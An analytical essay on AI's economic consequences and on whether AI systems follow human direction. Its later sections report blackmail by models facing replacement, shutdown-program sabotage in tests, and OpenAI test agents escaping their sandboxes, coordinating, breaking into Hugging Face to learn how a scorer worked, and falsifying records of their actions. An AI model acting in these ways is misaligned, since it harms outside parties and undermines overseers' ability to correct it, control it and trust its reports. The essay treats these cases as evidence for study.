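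However, when manufacturers displaced landowners, one group of people displaced another. For humanity's total share to shrink, AI systems would have to keep some of what they earned. Today the profits of an AI-run start-up belong to its human shareholders. Millidge therefore wants governments to prevent the emergence of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. He sees little commercial reason to build such systems, but one reader objected that an AI able to pursue long-term goals would be worth more to a company, as an employee with that ability is.

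His last point applies even if AIs own nothing. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, so investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster and harder to understand than human ones, so owners could lose practical control long before they lost any shares.

Another reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only surviving families and leaves out the French royal family and China's Qing dynasty. The heirs' wealth also fits Millidge's argument, because a duke can be rich without any say in how the county is run.

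A more serious objection is that the aristocrats' managers and manufacturers worked for themselves. If every AI worked faithfully for its owner, each owner would be like a landowner whose managers and manufacturers were devoted to making him richer. He would have no reason to fear that they knew more than he did. This objection succeeds only if developers can train AI to be that loyal and owners can tell that it is.

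### Ways to share ownership

How well ownership can protect people, if it can, depends largely on what they own. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing the gains from AI by how much control each gives people over the companies and machines that earn the money.

| Scheme | What people receive | What control they have |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
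| Universal basic income | Regular cash from the government | They vote for politicians who can tax and regulate companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the government holds | Their government also votes as a shareholder, even if the company moves abroad |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | They vote as shareholders and collect dividends directly |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Equipment or buildings of their own | They can direct the equipment or shut it down themselves |

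The order is not strict. A government fund that used its votes aggressively might influence a company more than millions of small shareholders would.

The kill switches are meant to replace the strike. Workers today can stop production by staying at home, and people in an automated economy could stop it by turning off their machines. Trammell and Ho describe this as an extreme case and warn that putting the switches in critical infrastructure could be very dangerous. The switches would also give people little bargaining power if they depended on the machines for food and heating.

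People could also take a basic income in cash and buy their own shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead of cash. People might save too little. A government might manage investments or install switches more cheaply than individuals could. And each person's ownership helps protect everyone else. Someone who sells her shares to pay for a holiday barely changes who controls the economy, but if millions do it, a few buyers could end up in control.

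They also think the fear that governments would abandon people who don't work may be too fatalistic. Nearly every rich country already supports the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. A critic could answer that the elderly vote, and that the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves.

Trammell and Ho's other example is taxation. When a rich person cheats on her taxes, other people's taxes fund the courts that make her pay, and those people keep contributing because the same courts would act against anyone who stopped. A group of wealthy AI owners could support everyone else indefinitely in this way. But this would break down if one owner became stronger than all the others combined, and Trammell and Ho understand why people would want a firmer guarantee.

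### Would inequality freeze?

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander responds to an essay that predicts permanent inequality. That essay argues that once AI does all the work, nobody will be able to get rich by working or starting a business. Everyone will also have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so the ratio between any two fortunes will never change.

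Alexander gives several reasons to doubt this. One is that early savers could do surprisingly well. Someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income at a 1,000-fold annual return would have $25 million a year later. The biggest wealth gap might then be between people alive during the transition and those born afterwards.

Alexander finds it quite likely that governments would intervene. Voters might tolerate billionaires who run useful companies but lose patience with immortal ones who do nothing. If all wealth grew at the same rate before tax, an annual wealth tax of 2%, with the proceeds going to others, would halve a fortune's share of total wealth in about 34 years. He also thinks power might remain spread across enough companies and governments that no group could overthrow the state.

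Who keeps control depends on whom the AI systems obey. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, puts the company's own rules first. Alexander suggested that the White House could ask AI companies to have their models follow the government in a conflict. That would give voters some influence over AI, but only while they controlled the government.

### Whether anyone would honour the shares

Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) rejects the idea that present-day shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies. Lermen argues that property depends on someone with enough power to enforce it. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. A chief executive whose superintelligent AI obeyed only him would be unlikely to step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him, and an AI that obeyed nobody would be even less likely to respect shareholders'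 ownership.

Lermen also doubts that people would be safe among many AI systems. The systems might respect one another's property to avoid the losses of fighting, but they would have no need to include people in the agreement. Even an AI that obeyed the letter of the law could probably trick people into signing their property away. And an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it was built.

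Alexander replied in the comments that people would keep nothing if the AI was misaligned, but property could survive if the AI followed its written instructions in the spirit its developers intended. A chief executive who wanted to make the AI loyal to himself would need help from the staff who train it, and would have to hide the change from colleagues, shareholders and the government. Alexander compared this to a hospital chief trying to get staff to poison patients he disliked.

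Critics answered that current models don't follow their instructions that faithfully, since they sometimes cheat at programming tasks. One pointed out that a whole company might turn its AI against everyone else's interests, so nobody would have to conspire against colleagues. Alexander's reply also gives more reason to think that owners would keep their wealth than that they would keep control. He referred the critics to an ending of *AI 2027* in which a small committee of executives and officials directs the AI. Money keeps its value and some investors become trillionaires, but they have less power than the committee.

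People might make their property safer by letting AI systems own some too. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as companies do. They argue that without these rights, people and AI systems would each have a strong reason to disempower the other, even if doing so caused great harm. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi argues that AI systems with property would come to rely on the property system and would not want to undermine it by stealing from people.

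Lermen would expect the AIs to protect only one another. Even if Assadi is right, his proposal has a drawback that follows from Millidge's argument. An AI that can own property can keep and reinvest what it earns, so people might keep everything they have now while their share of the economy steadily shrank.

### How much caution costs

Kulveit and colleagues expect people who refuse to delegate to AI to lose out to people who delegate. How quickly this would happen depends on how much human oversight slows a company down. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One keeps people in charge of important decisions and grows by 8% a year, while the other delegates everything and grows by 10%. After 50 years the second firm is 2.5 times as large, but the first still makes up 29% of their combined size. If the growth rates were 10% and 30%, the second firm would be more than 4,000 times as large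 after the same period.

People who think competition will force full delegation therefore have to show that oversight puts firms at a large disadvantage, and that lighter oversight wouldn't be enough to keep control. With lighter oversight, a firm might let AI make nearly every decision but keep spending limits and the power to replace the system.

A government could remove the disadvantage to firms that keep people in charge of critical decisions by requiring every firm within its borders to do so. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such rules, along with taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They call these measures stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade a rule the more it costs them, and because the economies whose people have the least control could become the most powerful. The rules would work only if countries coordinated.

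Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* underestimates the chance that people would organise. That paper, he writes, describes many ways a loss of control feeds on itself, but none in which it provokes resistance that slows it down. People also respond to what they expect. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and people who expect to lose control to AI might likewise act before they lose it. Jedlička claims only that the loss of control is unlikely to go smoothly, not that people would succeed in stopping it.

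People who think owners can keep the final say have to show that such resistance would produce rules that hold across rival firms and countries, and that the final say would still give owners real control. Aguirre's slowed-down chief executive kept every legal right to overrule her staff but could hardly use it. To detect this kind of loss, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

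## What the evidence shows about leads, profits and adoption

The economic arguments differ on how long a lead in AI would last, who would profit and how quickly AI would take over human work. By late 2026 there were figures on all three, but only for systems that still needed a good deal of human help, so they are better evidence about today's market than about what would follow AGI.

### How long leads last

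The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each language model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. By mid-2026, no later model had held it for as long as four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

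Companies lead for longer than that because a company can beat its own record. By November 2026, the record had passed from one AI company to another only 12 times, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Since GPT-4 lost the top spot, companies have therefore held it for an average of nearly three months at a time.

Some of these changes may also be measurement error. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In a later Epoch table, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points, but the plausible scores for both models ranged from about 158 to 170, so the two companies were effectively level.

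The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the best model's lead over other models has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. Epoch's data on short leads support him better than those percentages do, because the ECI has no natural zero. A percentage difference between two ECI scores means as little as saying that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C.

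Followers are also fairly close behind. The table gives Epoch's estimates, most of them from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Follower | Measure | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
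| Best open-weight model, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | Overall ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

By these measures, an open model is four months behind if a closed model had the same score four months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar lag of 3.4 months in June 2026, but pointed out that the best closed model was by then well ahead of the open one.

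Catching up could take longer than the lag suggests. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026 at 8 points and estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If open models improved at that rate, they would need about seven months to reach the closed models' current scores, and the closed models would have improved by then. Developers can also tune their models to public tests, which may make followers look closer than they are.

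A seven-month lag is now a gap of about 8 points. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed at seven months, the gap would be about 82 points, more than the rise from GPT-4 to the best model of November 2026. Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether the lag would stay the same. The evidence so far doesn't settle this, because leaders and followers have both relied mainly on human researchers.

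Epoch also mostly scores models that outsiders can use. A company that kept its best system to itself, as Hanson's UberTool planned to do, could have a much larger lead than the index shows.

### What the leaders earn

AI companies are growing very quickly but are still tiny next to the world economy. The table compares four sums with world output of $110 trillion.

| | Annual rate | Compared with world output |
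|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue, September 2026 | About $70 billion | 0.06% |
| Anthropic's revenue, end of July 2026 | More than $65 billion | 0.06% |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to July 2026, times four | $385 billion | 0.35% |
| Planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | About $725 billion | 0.66% |

The first two figures are unaudited run rates, which scale revenue from a recent period up to a full year. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* attributes OpenAI's figure to unnamed sources, and Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* attributes Anthropic's to a single source. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, published its results, and Fortune reported them in August. The Financial Times compiled the spending figure, which Tom's Hardware reported. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their spending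 plans.

Adding up the rows would count some money more than once. For example, OpenAI can use a customer's payment to pay a cloud company, which then spends it on Nvidia's chips.

Today's small shares are a poor guide to future ones if growth continues. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, so it had more than tripled by the September report. If it kept tripling every year, it would equal half of today's world output in about six years. Long before then, the company would have to replace a large part of the world's paid work, which is what the two sides dispute.

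The money also goes largely to suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. At its July run rate, the company's quarterly revenue would have been a little over $16 billion, so this spending would have used about three-fifths of it, or less if revenue kept rising.

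The four cloud companies plan to spend more than five times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Not all of this spending is for AI, but the two developers' sales are too small to pay for the expansion. The case for dominance relies on an AI workforce that pays for its own growth, and no such workforce exists yet at this scale. Investors are funding much of the growth in the hope that one will emerge.

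### Falling prices and expensive new models

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues collected current and past prices for running standard tests on AI models. They found that the price of a given level of performance fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. At a fivefold rate, work that costs $100 today would cost $20 in a year and $4 in two. But they warn that much of the progress on advanced tests has come from using more expensive models.

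OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example of both trends. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* gives its price as $10 for a million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $50 for a million of output, 2.5 times the price of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task.

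OpenAI could charge more than before because its new model was better than its older one, while Anthropic now had a cheaper rival with the same score. The next-best alternative limits what a company can charge, and in this market that alternative improves every few weeks.

Despite this, the leaders have kept growing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. Customers satisfied with older abilities would have had little reason to pay Anthropic, so many evidently pay for the best model, or for reliability and convenience. But these open models had only been out for a short time, so their effect on Anthropic's sales may come later.

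All of these price falls happened while several companies were competing, so they are a poor guide to what a company could charge if nobody else could match its system for years.

### Where the market is concentrated

The economist Akimitsu measured how concentrated each layer of the AI industry was in July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with four equal firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

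Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

| Layer | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | About 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
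| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | About 10,000 | 1 |

In Akimitsu's comparison of the layers at a single date, concentration therefore rises from the models towards the equipment and materials behind them. The first row is the least certain because its data come from OpenRouter, a single platform that lets software developers switch between models. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, so the market as a whole could be considerably more concentrated.

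Market concentration is also a poor guide to which firms earn the most. Nvidia has competitors, but its sales run at nearly eight times the roughly $50 billion a year that ASML expects. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a firm may have a large market share simply because it is more efficient.

For the raw materials used in chips, the danger is mostly that supplies stop. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. If gallium made up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive. But a factory that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

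These bottlenecks are an obstacle for an AI company seeking dominance, because it would need the cooperation of TSMC, ASML and several governments, none of which it controls. Countries can also use them against rivals. Akimitsu notes that antitrust authorities can't reach the most concentrated layers, because foreign companies or states control them, so governments fight over them with export controls and subsidies instead. This fits the strategy Davidson describes, in which a US-led alliance restricts chips to outgrow its rivals, but the bottlenecks also give those rivals a way to retaliate.

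Electricity is scarce for a different reason. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a connection to the grid. Davidson's company, whose capital doubles every month, could not wait that long, so its robots would have to build a private power supply. Current data aren't enough to estimate how fast they could build it.

The model layer looks much more concentrated by country than by company. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, and American ones released 68. Epoch AI, which looks only at the record-holders, finds that every one since 2023 has been American. Yet in July 2026 Chinese models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter. This shows that the best models aren't always the most used, as Ding would expect, although data from one platform can't show which country uses AI more widely.

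### How much work AI has taken over

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census Bureau figures reported in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. That is fast compared with the adoption of electricity, but the figure measures how many firms use AI, not how much of their work it does. If all firms were the same size and 22% of them each used AI for 5% of their work, AI would do only about 1% of all work.

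Larger firms have gone further in adopting AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Profits can stay flat even when AI saves firms money. Suppose two delivery firms each save $10 a parcel by using AI. If competition leads both to cut their prices by $10, their profits stay the same and their customers get the whole benefit. Nordhaus found that most innovations benefit customers in this way. The survey can't distinguish this case from one in which AI saves nothing. It is also weak evidence about an AI that could replace whole departments without years of reorganisation.

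The evidence on jobs is also mixed. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they put these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but the declines were not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused part of them.

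### What economists forecast

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups to predict how AI would affect the American economy: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. Answering the questions took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

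Participants first gave their overall forecasts. They then gave separate ones for three scenarios of what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- *Slow:* AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- *Moderate:* AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- *Rapid:* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

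An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045 to 2049. It groups the company employees and policy researchers together as AI experts.

| | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% |
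| In the rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Range for the rapid scenario (10th to 90th percentile) | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% |

Economists also expected that in the rapid scenario, the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or ten million jobs. The richest tenth of households would hold 80% of wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

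The economists predicted that machines better than people at most tasks would add only one percentage point to growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists their reasons. They expected slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. Some also thought that people might stop working, which would reduce measured output.

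The growth rates in the survey give some idea of whether one country would come to dominate, though the economists weren't asked about that. Suppose the United States starts with a quarter of world output and the rest of the world grows by 2.5% a year. If the United States grew by 3.5% a year for 25 years, its share would reach about 30%. At 7%, the top of the economists' range, it would reach 49%. Their central forecast is far from economic dominance, but an outcome they thought unlikely though possible would come close to it.

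Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about AI's long-run economic effects remained even when the experts were considering equally capable AI. More progress in AI might therefore not settle the argument until people can see its effects on the economy. By contrast, the economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about these effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

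The sample is a weakness. The team invited 4,866 experts, and only 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. Of the 69 economists they kept, two came from the group of well-known economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and continent made little difference, but people who spend eight hours on such a survey may differ from other economists in ways that weighting can't correct. Also, nobody has a track record of forecasting an economy in which machines can do most jobs.

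### Tool World and Agent World

A year before modelling two competing blocs, Sytsma (2025) compared two futures for a single economy in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*. In *Tool World*, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but can't replace them. In *Agent World*, AI systems count as extra workers and researchers, and their number grows with the supply of computing power.

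In both worlds, research produces new technology, but new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Growth stays slow in Tool World because only more human researchers can offset this difficulty, while in Agent World the number of artificial researchers can keep growing.

Sytsma used the model to run 1,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random. Output grew by 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and an average of 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, output in Agent World was on average 3.55 times that in Tool World.

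A few runs with explosive growth greatly raise these averages. An economy growing at Agent World's median rate of 4.6% would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's after 20 years. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma drew this number from a range that spans a factor of 1,000 and that he calls highly speculative.

He also found that partial automation of research added little to growth. Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World when AI made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but when AI made up at least 90%, Agent World's annual growth rate was more than 30 percentage points higher by 2045.

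If a country with a quarter of world output followed Agent World's path while everyone else followed Tool World's, its share would rise to 54% at the average ratio of 3.55, or to 36% at the ratio of 1.65. But Sytsma's model leaves out rivals, trade and copying, so it can't be used to judge whether one country could be the only one with AI agents for 20 years. It also assumes that the agents work reliably for people.

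Sytsma calculates that to make up for that lost growth, Tool World's safety and other benefits until 2045 would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current output, depending on how much people dislike risk. He considers this a modest loss if Tool World prevented a catastrophe.

### Whether AI speeds up its own development

The strongest arguments that advanced AI would bring economic dominance depend on AI that improves itself. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, and outsiders can't easily check them.

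Handing a quarter of the work to AI speeds up research only modestly. Suppose a project consists of 100 days of work in sequence and AI does 26 of them instantly. The project then takes 74 days, so research is about 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to take over 50 days to double the speed and 75 to quadruple it, which is the speedup Sytsma assumed for the upper end of his range in the two-bloc model. This fits the finding in an Anthropic system card (a safety report on a new model) that there had been no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

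The calculation could underestimate the speedup, because AI may also do research that nobody would otherwise have done. It could also overestimate it, because Claude's work takes time, people must supervise it, and experiments have to wait for chips.

Test scores don't clearly show an acceleration either. Epoch describes the rise of 14 points a year since September 2024 as a straight line. The line starts with OpenAI's o1-mini at 137 points, and extending it gives about 167 for November 2026. Globaia put the top score that month at 174, which is seven points higher, or about half a year of progress. The gap could be an early sign of AI speeding up its own development, but Epoch revises its scores as it adds new tests, so changes in the scale may explain part of it.

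If Claude's share of the research kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would pass half in early 2027. Whether it does depends on the remaining tasks. If they resemble the ones Claude already leads, the pace of research could soon double. But if they are bottlenecks, such as choosing which problems are worth working on, Claude's share could stall well before research becomes much faster.

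## What the evidence shows about following human direction

Sytsma's Agent World and nearly every argument that the owner of AI agents would come to dominate the economy depend on the agents doing what people want. By late 2026 researchers had tested this in staged situations where a model could gain by disobeying. Some models had also disobeyed outside those tests, most seriously by breaking into another company's computers. It is not clear that more capable models are more obedient. OpenAI's newest model seems to break fewer rules than the previous one in everyday work, but it did worse in one difficult test, and a single violation can now do far more damage.

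### Three explanations for disobedience

Suppose a plumber comes to fix a tap and knocks a hole in the neighbour's wall. He might have done it for any of three reasons, and the remedy depends on which one.

| Explanation | The plumber's reason | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood scope | He thought the neighbour's wall was part of the job | Clearer instructions |
| Pursuit of a score | He needed the hole to pass an inspection | Inspections that don't reward shortcuts |
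| Aims of his own | He wanted the neighbour's copper pipes | Changing what he wants, or watching him closely |

An owner can easily fix misunderstandings. Score-seeking is harder to fix, because developers train AI by scoring it and can't check every way of earning points. A system with its own aims would worry an owner most, since it might behave well until it could safely stop doing so.

The explanations can also be hard to tell apart. If training rewards a shortcut often enough, a model may keep using it when nobody is scoring its work, and from the outside that looks much like the model pursuing its own aim.

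### Blackmail at an imaginary company

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. According to the paper's highlights, reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the models worked for fictional companies, had harmless business goals and could send emails on their own. Each model then received information that the company planned to replace it, or that the company's new direction conflicted with the model's goal.

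The best-known version began as a test of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's description, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. In one version of the later study, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both tried blackmail in 96% of runs.

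Some models in the study used blackmail when they faced replacement, even though they had no conflict with the company's goals. Neither a misunderstanding nor the pursuit of a test score explains this well, so the study is the strongest evidence from a staged scenario that a system can have something like an aim of its own.

Critics called the scenario contrived, and Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. The models misbehaved when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal, whereas a real employee can usually complain, ask for a meeting or resign. The 96% rate measures how often a model resorts to blackmail in that situation, not how often the situation arises. If it arose in one task in a million, blackmail would be about that rare too.

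Another objection was that the models had recognised a test and were playing along. In response, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to say whether it thought the situation was real. The model blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and about 7% of those where it said it wasn't. This counts against the objection, though whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail more likely.

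### Tests of shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut the model down. According to Thorstad, the researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

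Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous. The model had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but nobody had said which came first. When they stated plainly that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering.

Palisade's fuller study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Clearer wording often reduced interference, but in the worst case a model interfered in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to, so ambiguity can't fully explain that model's behavior. Thorstad argues that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

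Thorstad also separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. The second is that some future systems will too, unless developers do a lot to prevent it. The third is that some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results support the first claim. Thorstad doubts that they are much evidence for the third, since a model that resists shutdown to finish a maths exercise may still stop when it understands that continuing would lead to catastrophe.

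The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran a similar test in October 2026 on a new Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown program in 39% of trials when it was given only a warning. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania* adds that the figure fell to 2.56% when Fangcun told the model to allow shutdown.

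One sentence removed more than nine-tenths of the resistance, which suggests that most of it came from unclear priorities. The rest could still matter to an owner, because a firm that shut down 10,000 such agents a day, each clearly instructed to allow it, would have about 256 that interfered. Fangcun's researchers warn that the result doesn't mean the model consciously tried to avoid shutdown.

The new model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in tests of blackmail and explicit shutdown instructions. But it often seemed to recognise it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. In one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

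### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack a real company. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code.

OpenAI ran the agents in closed computer environments intended to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It left out some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents found ways around the barriers and set up a shared message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

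| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decide it needn't stop |
| July 4–7 | Agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI takes it offline, adds protections and resumes testing |
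| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices unusual activity, connects it to Hugging Face and moves to contain it |

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

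The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

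OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. METR instead thinks the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the codes.

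They were like students who already have the answers to an exam but break into the exam board's office to find out how it awards marks, because they think the examiner will check their working. But OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the code, so the attack could not have improved anyone's score.

Both readings treat the pursuit of a score as central, and OpenAI's review of the research model's training supports them. The review found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that training had rewarded some of it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software got hold of the original, copied it and received a high score.

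Misunderstanding explains much less. The instructions clearly specified which weakness the agents had to use. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, many agents described the attack as outside their task or unethical before they joined it. Some refused, and one called the activity on the board "clearly unethical". Others were easily persuaded. One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

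Score-seeking doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior either. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. A few arranged for the board to receive information about the scorer after they had submitted their answers and their own runs had ended. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do these things, and one that wanted above all to keep running would not volunteer for experiments that might crash it.

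OpenAI's explanation is that it had trained its models to work in teams, and that the habit of helping other agents spread to situations where nobody had asked for help. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is what one would expect from the argument about instrumental goals, although the agents' underlying goal was still to pass a test.

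At least 7% of the agents whose records METR read had also falsified some record of their own actions. The falsifications METR found were small trials, and the agents' written reasons always concerned the automated scorer, never the people at OpenAI.

### A workforce that organised itself

Dai argues that copies of one AI could run an enormous firm because they would all share its owner's aims. In the attack, nearly all of the agents were copies of one model, and they coordinated easily. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others divided up the work and settled on rules for who could veto a plan. But they were working on a project that the owner hadn't chosen and didn't know about, so copies of a model can evidently share aims with one another without sharing them with the company that runs them.

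The agents were also less efficient than Dai's ideal firm. They duplicated one another's work, ignored requests to pause and overwrote shared files. Rohin Shah had expected similar problems among workers who agree on a goal but still have to communicate.

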